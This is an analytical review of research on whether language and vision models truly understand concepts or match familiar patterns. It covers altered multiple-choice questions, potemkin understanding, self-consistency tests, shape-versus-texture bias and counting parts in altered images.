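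Attempts to fix the problem also look less effective when tested on matched pairs. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering raised its score on an earlier set of questions from 65.8% to 74.8%, but lowered its selectivity on the matched pairs by 0.04. Of twelve planned comparisons between prompts, only one showed a reliable improvement, also of 0.04.

Automatic grading can create a similar error. Li and colleagues told a grading model which requirement each pair of questions was about. On the questions where that requirement was absent, the model marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong.

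### None of the other answers

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, changed multiple-choice questions by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", which became the new correct option. A model can then no longer pick the right option by recognising words that go with the question. The table gives results for five of the 16 models on the English version of MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions.

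| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% |

Across all models and question sets, the relative drops ranged from 10% to 93%. Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret a large drop as a sign that a model was relying on memory. But guessing among four options would give 25%, so a model that scores 9% must be avoiding the new option. They note that "none of the others" is common in exams but seldom right. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have learned that this option is usually wrong, which is different from memorising these particular questions.

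The researchers also used university entrance questions that had never been public. The average drop was 50% on those and 57% on MMLU, so having seen the questions before can explain only a small part of the drop. *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026), a later account of the work, reports much smaller drops for recent models trained to reason. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* reports the same pattern in a medical version of the test, where GPT-4o lost 36.8 percentage points on 68 questions and DeepSeek-R1 lost 8.8.

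### Predicting people without the instructions

Centaur is a language model that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, its training data contained more than ten million decisions by 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Each input consists of the instructions and a written record of what the participant saw and did. In one task, people learn which trees to plant in which garden.

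In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) altered this input in three ways for the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. They removed the instructions, kept only the participant's choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to output "J" at every choice, regardless of the rest of the text.

Centaur was instructed to always choose J. If it had followed this instruction, its predictions would have been poor, because the real participants did not always choose J. But it predicted their choices better than specialised psychological models on all four tasks, as it did with no instructions. Given only the sequence of choices, it predicted better than the specialised models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as how often people repeat their last choice, and does not truly understand the instructions.

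Centaur's result when given only the choices supports the claim about cues. The false instruction is weaker evidence, because the choices that follow it show the participant disobeying it. After a few such choices, a good predictor should ignore the instruction too. Centaur also did better with the original instructions than with any of the altered inputs, so the removed text helped somewhat. A stronger test would change the instructions in a way that changes what people do, such as rewarding them for the worst option, and compare Centaur's predictions with the choices of new participants.

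### What else can lower the score?

An altered question can be harder than the original. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, cite a study in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the right answer. This is a relative drop of 32%, slightly more than GPT-4o's on MMLU, although the questions were different. In their own tests of 28 models, scores fell least in mathematics, where a model can calculate the answer and then look for it among the options, whereas in a subject such as business ethics it has to weigh and reject each option.

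Replacing the correct option with "none of the above" can also make a question ambiguous. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question about the name for an unborn animal that already has the basic structure of its kind. The correct option is "a fetus", but if "none of the above" replaces it, a test-taker might reasonably choose another option, "an embryo", as close enough. Using GPT-4 and some checks by hand, they judged only about 60% of MMLU questions suitable for the change, averaged across subjects. Sánchez Salido and colleagues changed 13,346 of the roughly 14,000 questions, so ambiguity probably accounts for part of the drop they found.

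When a well-known riddle is changed, giving the original answer might also be reasonable, because the asker may have made a mistake. Suppose that of every 1,000 people who type the cowboy riddle, 980 copy it correctly, 15 write "Monday" by mistake and 5 write it on purpose. Three quarters of those who write "Monday" would then want the answer about the horse. The most helpful reply would answer the question as written and mention the original riddle, but Fascendini and colleagues asked for one definitive answer.

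They reply to a related objection, that it is statistically rational to look for a trick in anything that resembles a riddle. Whatever we call the process, they argue, the models do not evaluate whether the question needs a trick. The models' answers do not establish this, since a model could detect the change and still guess that it was a mistake. Telling the models that the wording is exact would help separate the two explanations. However, a suspected mistake cannot explain the car-wash errors, because "walk" is not the answer to a better-known version of that question.

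### Recovering meaning from nonsense words

Some changes that seem far more drastic do surprisingly little harm. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most or all of the nouns, verbs and other content words in texts with invented strings. They kept the word order, numbers, small words such as "in" and "the", and endings such as "-ing". They asked language models to translate the result into ordinary English. For example, "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" became "He dragged a spare chair".

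One passage used the labels on hearing aids as an example to explain that US federal law overrides state law. Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the legal principle and the structure of the argument, but guessed that the labels were on cigarettes. The passage came from a published paper, so the model may have seen it in training. To rule this out, the researchers also used texts too new to be in any training data, including a sports report published on the day of the test. Gemini correctly turned a phrase with two numbers and almost no English nouns or verbs into "88 receptions for 884 yards", and identified a one-year contract for $12 million.

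Gemini recovered the topic and the form of the argument better than the opinion of the report's writer. The writer warned that one excellent season had followed seven mediocre ones, but Gemini's version described earlier seasons of "steady growth".

A third text was a Reddit post by someone who had bought *ontbijtspek*, a Dutch bacon, and wondered if it was safe to eat raw. The translation by OpenAI's o3 correctly conveyed that the writer was worried about food from a grocery shop but got many details wrong. When the researchers put back one word, "Netherlands", the translation was close to the original, except that the meat was beef instead of pork. The model had evidently combined the sentence structure with what it had learned about Dutch food.

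These are selected examples, and Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas plan to publish the full results separately. But even a few successes on new texts would be hard to explain if the model depended on familiar content words. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern matching is an ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it. The patterns here are more abstract than particular words because they can stay the same when the nouns and verbs change, though they are still patterns of English.

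Language models' ability to recognise a text from very few of its words may also help explain their errors on altered riddles. Models still recognised Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" after the researchers replaced nearly every word in its first verse with "BLANK". A model that can do this will also match an altered riddle to the original, and must then check whether the difference matters.

### Following the rules of an invented language

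*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* uses tasks in which familiar English patterns often lead to the wrong answer, whereas in the nonsense texts these patterns help a model find the right one. The paper argues against a strong version of the "stochastic parrot" view, in which language models can only reuse fairly superficial patterns, such as which words tend to appear together.

The researchers described the rules of fictional languages in plain English and gave no examples of the output. The languages combined features that are rare or unknown in real ones. Suppose a simpler fictional language reverses English word order and marks a plural by doubling the first letter. "Dogs chase cats" then becomes "ccat chase ddog". This string is extremely unlikely to appear in ordinary text, so a model that produces it has probably used the rules.

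The study used three kinds of task. One compared prompts that contained certain material with prompts that told the model to use it. Another tested whether an instruction could change how closely the words in an output were related in meaning. The third compared the model's translations with an answer key.

The models were GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction training, and Qwen with and without written reasoning before its answer. Each produced 50 outputs for every rule. Most rules came in three wordings in case the phrasing affected the results. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly.

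An exact match to a long and unlikely translation is strong evidence that models can sometimes go beyond superficial patterns. It doesn't show that they do so reliably, and the researchers claim only that some models can under some conditions. They also count a shift in the right direction as evidence, even when the output is not fully correct. Li and colleagues found such a shift too, with every model less likely to answer "walk" when the car was needed. They called the result a failure because the shift was usually too small to change the answer. Both studies can be right, because a model can use a rule to some extent and still often get the answer wrong.

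### Do newer models still fail?

The newest models in these studies still make such errors, though less often than older ones on some tests. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions and let the models answer "abstain". They looked at the questions each model had answered correctly in every run of the original test, to exclude those it couldn't solve. GPT-4.1-mini still chose a wrong option on 27.6% of these, compared with 12.8% for GPT-5-mini, 10.2% for GPT-5 and 9.1% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. The rate was 19.4% for Claude Sonnet 5, so newer models do not always make fewer errors.

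These figures come from prompts that included an instruction to abstain if no option was valid. When the prompt included only the penalty for wrong answers, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions, more than three times its rate with the instruction. Much of its error rate therefore depended on the normally sensible assumption that one of the options was right.

The scoring rule might also have encouraged guessing. A correct answer earned 4 points, a wrong one lost 1, and abstaining earned 0. If p is the probability that an option is correct, choosing it pays on average when

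4p − (1 − p) > 0

which means whenever p is above 20%. With a penalty of 2 points, the threshold rises to 33%. But GPT-5-mini's error rate stayed at about 13% whether the penalty was half a point, 1 point or 2 points, so calculated guessing is unlikely to be the main cause.

GPT-5-mini did much worse outside mathematics. On 340 questions from many subjects, it chose a wrong option on 42.2% of those it had previously answered correctly. This set also differed from the mathematics set in size and number of options, so the subject may not be the only reason.

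None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The riddle study covered models up to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all without extended reasoning. Li and colleagues tested the July 2026 versions of the same three models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and six others, all with default reasoning settings. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as selective as the human raters overall, but even the strongest models in that study applied requirements that were absent in at least 12% of their answers.

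## Can a model define a concept and still fail to use it?

Altered riddles and word problems test one use of a concept under new conditions, while other tests compare different uses of the same concept, such as defining it and applying it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, but then supplied words for a poem in that scheme that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that they didn't rhyme. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that no person would give this combination of answers. They call the failure *potemkin understanding*, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

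### Why short exams work for people

An exam can include only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams still work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question can reveal the mistake.

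Suppose, for illustration, that people understand "haiku" in only three ways. The table shows whether each of them would call a poem a haiku.

| Poem's syllables | Correct rule: 5-7-5 | Mistaken rule: 5-8-5 | Mistaken rule: any three lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5-7-5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| B: 5-8-5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| C: 4-6-4 | No | No | Yes |

Only someone with the correct rule rejects poem B, so B alone is a complete exam. A and C together are another. Mancoridis and colleagues call such an exam a *keystone set*, a minimal set of questions that no person can answer correctly without interpreting the concept correctly.

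A program might call a poem a haiku whenever it contains the word "snow". If B doesn't mention snow, the program passes the exam, although its rule has nothing to do with haiku. The exam misses this mistake because it was designed to catch the ones people make. In general, a keystone set is a valid test of a language model if the model can misunderstand the concept only in the ways people do.

This reasoning is sound, but the definition of potemkin understanding covers any system that passes the keystone set and then departs from the correct interpretation anywhere. A poet who knows the rule but once miscounts a line would meet the definition, because the framework doesn't distinguish slips from misunderstandings.

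### Testing definitions against use

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The 32 concepts were 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. The keystone was a correct definition, which the models gave 94.2% of the time. The models then had to classify examples, write new ones under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept.

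The *potemkin rate* is the share of questions about using a concept that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. Suppose a model defines nine out of ten concepts correctly, then answers ten yes-or-no classification questions about each of the nine. If it gets 18 of the 90 wrong, its error rate is 20%. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so the researchers double the error rate to make 1 equal to chance. The model's potemkin rate is therefore 0.40. If the model also writes one example of each of the nine concepts and gets three wrong, its potemkin rate for writing examples is 3/9, or 0.33, without doubling.

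The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing. Only the classification figures had been doubled, so the models misclassified about 27.5% of examples and had a 40% error rate on each of the other two tasks. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse, but it mistakenly halves all the figures to undo it.

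The overall figures hide large differences between subjects. This table gives plain error rates, averaged over the seven models.

| | Classifying | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were best at recognising examples in game theory but worst at constructing them, and the reverse was true for psychological biases. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, misclassified only 9% of the game theory examples, but 63% of those it constructed were wrong. This unevenness suggests that the models had not simply memorised definitions, since one would then expect them to do badly at every use.

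The tasks may explain part of this pattern. A model might have to construct a 3×3 table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). That takes trial and error as well as an understanding of the concept. For the biases, the models had to say whether Reddit posts showed, for instance, catastrophising, and the researchers took the majority view of three psychologists as correct. The LessWrong post describes this method as odd. A model that disagrees with two psychologists about a post may still know what catastrophising is.

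Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter keystone that required several correct classifications as well as the definition. This improved later performance only modestly, so the ease of giving a definition can only partly explain the failures. Their standard for success was also demanding, since a model had to answer ten further questions. If it needed all ten right, a model with 90% accuracy on each would succeed only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

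### Syllables, rhymes and other obstacles

Four of the twelve literary techniques depend on sound: the haiku, the Shakespearean sonnet, the slant rhyme and the anapest (two unstressed syllables followed by a stressed one). A language model's tokens often don't match syllables and don't indicate pronunciation. The model can therefore correctly define a haiku as three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables and still miscount the syllables.

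Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, measured this obstacle by training linear probes to tell from a model's activity whether two words rhyme. They left out pairs with the same last three letters. For GPT-2, the best probe was right 66.2% of the time. Putting slashes between the letters, which forced the model to process each letter separately, raised accuracy to 79.1%. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 85.1%. The slashes add no information about what a rhyme is, so part of the difficulty comes from the form of the input. However, these models are much smaller than most of those in the potemkin study.

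More recent models can write haiku reliably, at least in Japanese. Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, gave models six example poems and asked for new ones with the 5-7-5 pattern and a word indicating the season. In a small sample, 91.7% of GPT-5's haiku and all of Gemini 2.5's met both requirements. Japanese haiku are measured in morae (units of timing), and Japanese phonetic characters usually stand for one mora each, which may make counting easier than in English.

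Tokens can't explain the failures in game theory, but difficulty carrying out a procedure might. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes a correct algorithm for a problem but makes mistakes when it follows the steps itself. An ordinary computer program running the same algorithm gets the right answer, so the model evidently had the right method and lacked only the ability to keep track of the steps. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about proofs in an unfamiliar formal language, where models had largely sound ideas about the logic but often broke the language's rules when writing them down.

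### Do people define better than they apply?

The claim that no person would fail in this way needs evidence about people, but Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give their questions to any. They used their own judgement to select examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. The LessWrong post's author replies that students often pass exams by memorising definitions they can't apply, but still doubts that people would make as many errors as the models did.

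Research on mathematics teaching supports the first part of this reply. *Surprises from mathematics education research* (Asghari, 2026) revisits a 2004 article by Edwards and Ward on how students use and misuse definitions. Besides a term's formal definition, students have a *concept image*, the pictures and examples they associate with the term, and they don't readily give up the image when it conflicts with the definition. *The Role of Definitions in Example Classification* (2009) found that students' own ideas of "increasing" and "decreasing" sequences could be inconsistent with the definitions. In the Kendlers' experiments with cups, some children said the right answer aloud while choosing the wrong cup.

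People and models also make some of the same errors. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), both could tell when soup would get warmer, but did poorly when the soup was on a table and the right answer was "colder".

A correct definition therefore doesn't guarantee understanding even in people. The gap between defining a concept and using it could still be unusually large in models, but testing that would require people who had defined the same 32 concepts correctly to attempt the same tasks. Without that comparison, the 40% error rates show that a model's definition is a poor guide to what it can do with the concept, but not that its misunderstandings are unlike any human's.

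### Asking a model to judge its own answers

A model that applies a concept wrongly might have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or it might apply different ideas on different occasions. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, each model then judged whether each text it had written was an example. The *incoherence* score is twice the share of judgments that contradict the text's original label, so 0 means no contradictions and 1 means as many as random answers would give.

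The average score was 0.22, which means a model's answers disagreed with each other in 11% of cases. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03, so its answers were almost always consistent. GPT-4o scored 0.64, which is too high for all its mistakes to come from one consistent misconception.

A second procedure needs no expert to mark the answers. After a model answers an exam question correctly, it writes five new questions about the same concept, answers them, and grades its answers. Because a model might approve everything, it also inserts a subtle error into each answer and grades the altered version. The potemkin rate was 0.62, which means the models gave the wrong verdict 31% of the time.

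Mancoridis and colleagues call the procedure's count of failures a lower bound. If a model gives an answer and then judges it incorrect, either the answer or the judgment is wrong, and the procedure counts one failure without needing to determine which. If the model gives a wrong answer and then approves it, the procedure misses both mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a Claude model correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers were third cousins, then failed to accept its own answer.

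Strictly, this is a lower bound on mistakes of all kinds. An arithmetic slip can make an answer wrong even if the model has the concept. If a model fails to insert a real error when asked to, "correct" is the right verdict but still counts against it. Models were also prompted to approve an answer only if its reasoning was completely correct too, so they may have rejected some answers because they read that instruction strictly.

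The models also rank very differently on the two measures. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the least coherent but had two of the three lowest potemkin rates on the second procedure. Gemini 2.0 had an incoherence score of only 0.09 but the highest potemkin rate, 0.86. According to the LessWrong post, reasoning models were also more coherent without having lower potemkin rates. A likely reason is that a non-example of a concept is much easier to recognise than a subtle error in an otherwise good answer, so the second procedure depends more on careful checking.

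### Consistency is not correctness

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, extended the idea to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 491 concepts. In each of twelve tests, a model produces something with a stated property and later checks whether the property is there. It might write an example of a concept, give a right answer with a wrong explanation, or rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct. The score corrects for chance:

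consistency = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

When models judged their own examples of a concept, they agreed with themselves 94.5% of the time on average, which on a yes-or-no test gives a score of (0.945 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.89. For their own non-examples, the average score was 0.67, or 83.5% agreement. Mistral Large scored −0.44 on non-examples, meaning it disagreed with itself 72% of the time.

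On a yes-or-no test, the earlier incoherence score is 1 minus this one. The two averages therefore correspond to incoherence scores of 0.11 and 0.33, whose midpoint, 0.22, matches the 2025 result. The newer study confirms that models often apply a concept differently when writing and when judging, but it doesn't confirm the earlier ranking of models. GPT-4o, the least coherent model in 2025, was almost perfectly consistent on several of the new tests of examples and properties. The concepts and prompts had changed, so a model's coherence seems to depend heavily on what the tester asks. Results also varied by chance when Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 tests five times each with identical prompts, with about 8% of the results differing from the most common one.

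Models did worst when they had to give a right answer with incomplete reasoning and then recognise that the reasoning was incomplete. The average was −0.08, no better than guessing, partly because of a flaw in the instructions. Their example of incomplete reasoning is to answer "Which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime?" by saying that 11 is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. That reasoning is complete, because it rules out the other three options, and 11 doesn't need checking for larger divisors since 5² is more than 11.

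Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared models' consistency with how often they repeated medical mistakes from a set that doctors had confirmed. More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, which is the dilemma in the paper's title, and this held after adjusting for their scores on medical exam questions. The study estimates that a 0.2 increase in consistency goes with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

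The evidence that more consistent models make more mistakes is thin. Within any one model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept, so the evidence comes only from differences among ten models. The link also became much weaker without the test of incomplete reasoning. Training can apparently improve consistency without causing more mistakes. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) reports that models trained for both agreement and correctness became better at producing answers and no worse at judging them.

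A model that rejects its own example of a concept gives evidence that something is wrong, but approval is equally compatible with the right concept and a stable misconception. Someone who believes that a haiku has 5, 8 and 5 syllables will write one that way and then approve it.

### Do reasoning models still show the gap?

Newer models narrow the gap between stating a principle and acting on it, but they don't close it. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested this in a game where competing sellers choose their locations. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini stated the right principle in 18.5 to 33.3% of cases, but it acted correctly in only one of 135. GPT-5-mini acted correctly in 7.4 to 25.9%. With the most successful prompt, it acted correctly as often as it stated the right principle, and the paper reports this as closing the gap. But these weren't always the same cases, and in 14.8%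 the model still stated the principle without following it.

Whether a model appears to know a definition can depend on the task. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to judge whether definitions were correct instead of writing them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both with reasoning, failed to accept correct definitions for at least a quarter of the terms. Models were generally better at rejecting false definitions.

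In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) had nine reasoning models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, solve mathematics problems and grade other solutions. Some of these solutions had the right final answer but flawed reasoning, because the researchers had shuffled the steps, deleted one, removed a necessary fact from the question or made the argument circular. All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the problems, but GPT-5 identified only 51.6% of the flawed solutions as flawed, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, identified 83.4%.

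This time there were also 195 human participants, who solved 80.8% of their problems and caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions, a gap of about six points. Some of the models' problems were harder than theirs, so the absolute scores aren't directly comparable. People took less time to grade than to solve, while the models wrote more when grading flawed solutions than when solving the problems.

Sun and colleagues attribute the models' mistaken approvals of flawed solutions to the correct final answers. The models often solved the problem themselves, saw that the answers matched, and then overlooked or excused the faulty steps. When the researchers added 1 to the final answer and left the reasoning alone, four smaller models reversed 50 to 87% of their mistaken approvals. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since a grader who had missed the original flaw should still reject a wrong answer.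 Stronger evidence is that the models also began to criticise the faulty steps when the researchers changed only the models' internal representation of the answer.

Some of the flaws are open to dispute. In one circular solution, a student is asked how many of 60 vehicles are trucks if there are twice as many cars as trucks. The student cites an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that the answer is 20, because doubling it for the cars completes the 60. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks. The student never derives the answer, but 20 + 40 does equal 60, so the solution at least contains a valid check. People also scored close to chance when the flaw was a missing step. Shuffled steps are a clearer flaw, and Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on them than the other models.

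## Do vision models recognise concepts or appearances?

A network can recognise a cat in an ordinary photograph from either its shape or its fur. To find out which one networks use, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture conflict. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the textures of another, to cover a cat with elephant skin. People still saw a cat, but ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, gave its highest probability, 63.9%, to "Indian elephant".

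### Cat shapes and elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of these *cue-conflict* images from 16 kinds of object, including bears, bottles and clocks. They tested four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the usual design for image recognition at the time, all trained on ImageNet. The networks had already classified every original object and texture correctly, so they could recognise both of the answers that a picture suggested. The score was

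shape share = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither don't count. People scored 95.9%. The networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%.

The training pictures explain much of this. The researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the object, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the repainted images. Its shape share was 81%, so a ResNet-50 can evidently learn shapes, but ordinary photographs had not required it to. A network that could use only patches nine pixels wide still had the right answer among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of the repainted ones.

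Networks trained on repainted photographs also handled ordinary ones much better than the reverse. By the same top-five measure, a ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs scored 82.6% on ordinary ones without any further training, while one trained on ordinary photographs scored 16.4% on repainted ones.

### Problems with the test

Later researchers found several flaws in the experiment. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the elephant skin also covers the picture's background, which gives the texture more area than the shape. The textures also keep some colour and pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the objects, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture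 from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores by as much as training on repainted pictures did.

The shape share can also mislead because it counts only the answers that match the shape or the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same shape share, 80%, as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When they let CNNs choose from all their classes, only 4% of the answers matched the shape and 21% the texture, so the shape share described only about a quarter of the answers. People also had trouble with the pictures, and agreed with each other only weakly when naming the texture.

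Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from normal photographs. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after they smoothed away texture. When they cut the picture into a 6×6 grid and shuffled the pieces, it kept only 28%, compared with 65% for ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, and 76% for people. They conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, such as the outlines of parts, rather than texture. But by their own measures, the smoothing left about half of the texture, while the shuffling removed more than four fifths of the shape, so comparing the two losses is biased towards shape. The difference between ResNet-50 and people on the same shuffled pictures is better evidence. It suggests that the older networks depended much more than people do on small details staying in place, whether we call those details texture or local shape.

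### What newer models prefer

Models trained on images and text tend to favour shape over texture. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found this in vision-language models, and also found that a prompt could shift their answers towards texture with little loss of accuracy. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), language guidance during training shifted image networks from texture towards shape.

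Kim and colleagues built a revised test with separate pictures of pure shapes and pure textures. A network scores 1 if it ranks the right class first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. ResNet-50 scored almost equally on shapes and textures. OpenCLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, another large vision model, scored higher on shapes. But the shapes came from objects such as clocks and hourglasses, and the textures from others such as strawberries and brain coral. The test therefore measures how well a network recognises each cue alone. The cue it recognises better may not be the one it would follow if the two conflicted in one object.

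A model's default preference is also weak evidence of what it can recognise. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested current vision-language models on seven other conflicts, including one between an object and the name of a different object written across it. Gemma-4-12B chose the pictured object 93.4% of the time. When prompted to go by the text, it chose the written word 98.7% of the time, so it could evidently recognise both.

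Other preferences were harder to change. In one conflict, the researchers combined a blurred version of one object with the fine detail of another. People named the blurred object 79.5% of the time and Gemma-4-12B 44.1%. Asking the model for the blurred object raised its rate only to 56.5%. For several of the cues that resisted prompting, Gavrikov and colleagues found that linear probes had difficulty reading the cue from the models' representation of the picture. The models may therefore lack the information those cues carry, and not just prefer other cues.

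### Animals with an extra leg

Pictures of altered objects test whether a model still uses the picture once it has recognised the object. This is almost the reverse of testing whether it looks past an object's surface, as cue-conflict images do. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add one leg to pictures of 91 kinds of animal, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. Five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures, but they counted the altered animals' legs correctly only 2.12% of the time on average.

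Average accuracy was 17.05% across seven kinds of picture, which also included logos, flags, game boards and optical illusions. Three quarters of the answers would have been right for the familiar version. Removing the background raised accuracy to 38.14%, so a familiar setting seems to encourage the familiar answer. People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%, so not all the pictures were easy for them either.

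For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made a larger set of 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one with a changed number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. They kept most of the numbers small because models also miscount large groups of ordinary objects. The table gives accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions.

| | Normal picture | Altered picture |
|---|---|---|
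| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

The human figures are majority votes of 25 people per picture, so a typical individual probably scored somewhat lower. Of the models' errors on altered pictures, 77% were the usual number of parts for that object. Models gave the usual number far more often when a part was missing (64 to 67%) than when parts were added (22 to 36%). The models' scores are much higher than the 2.12% for extra legs, but the two studies used different models, objects and edits, so the difference does not measure progress.

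These errors resemble those on the altered riddles. A model that reports four legs on a five-legged dog has recognised the dog and retrieved the fact that dogs have four legs, without checking whether that holds for this dog.

Both studies argue that the models take in the extra part but fail to use it. Vo and colleagues report that linear probes on the part of a model that processes images reached 95.26% accuracy on the leg-counting task. None of the five models has public weights, so the probes must have used other models, and they may have detected traces of the editing instead of legs. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models paid more attention to the relevant parts when they answered correctly. Forcing more attention onto those parts raised accuracy by only 3.3 points, even though the researchers chose the best of twelve settings for each model. Warning the models that some pictures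 were altered added 4.3 points, and letting four of them reason before answering added 3.8, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

### The same board under the opposite rule

A tester can rule out poor vision as the cause of a model's errors by keeping the picture the same and changing the task. Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, gave 14 models pictures of finished games such as noughts and crosses and Reversi, and asked who had won or lost. In half the questions, the prompt reversed the usual rule, so that three in a row lost the game or the player with fewer pieces won. Each game had two players, so guessing would score 50%.

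| How the question was asked | Usual rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Winner" and "loser" | 67.1% | 52.5% |
| Invented words instead | 65.4% | 63.1% |
| Invented words, explained as a good and a bad outcome | 66.2% | 53.5% |
| Directly, such as who has fewer pieces | 71.0% | 68.8% |
| "Winner" and "loser", with the board as text | 69.2% | 58.6% |
| "Winner" and "loser", with reasoning first | 85.0% | 74.1% |

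The boards were identical under both rules, so the 14.6-point gap in the first row can't come from how well the models saw them. The gap nearly disappeared when invented words replaced "winner" and "loser", and returned when the prompt explained that one of the invented words meant a good outcome. The models could apply the reversed rule, but the familiar meaning of winning interfered when they tried to use it.

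The models also got about three in ten of the direct questions wrong, though these asked only who had more pieces or a completed row. Giving them the board as text did not help much, so poor vision is unlikely to be the main cause of these errors either.

Alam also trained models further on one of the rules. The models improved on that rule and got worse at the opposite one, while training on both rules improved both. As with the reversed tasks in earlier transfer experiments, the decline on the opposite rule alone doesn't establish whether a model had learned a concept of winning or a set of links between boards and answers.

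### Puzzles made of coloured grids

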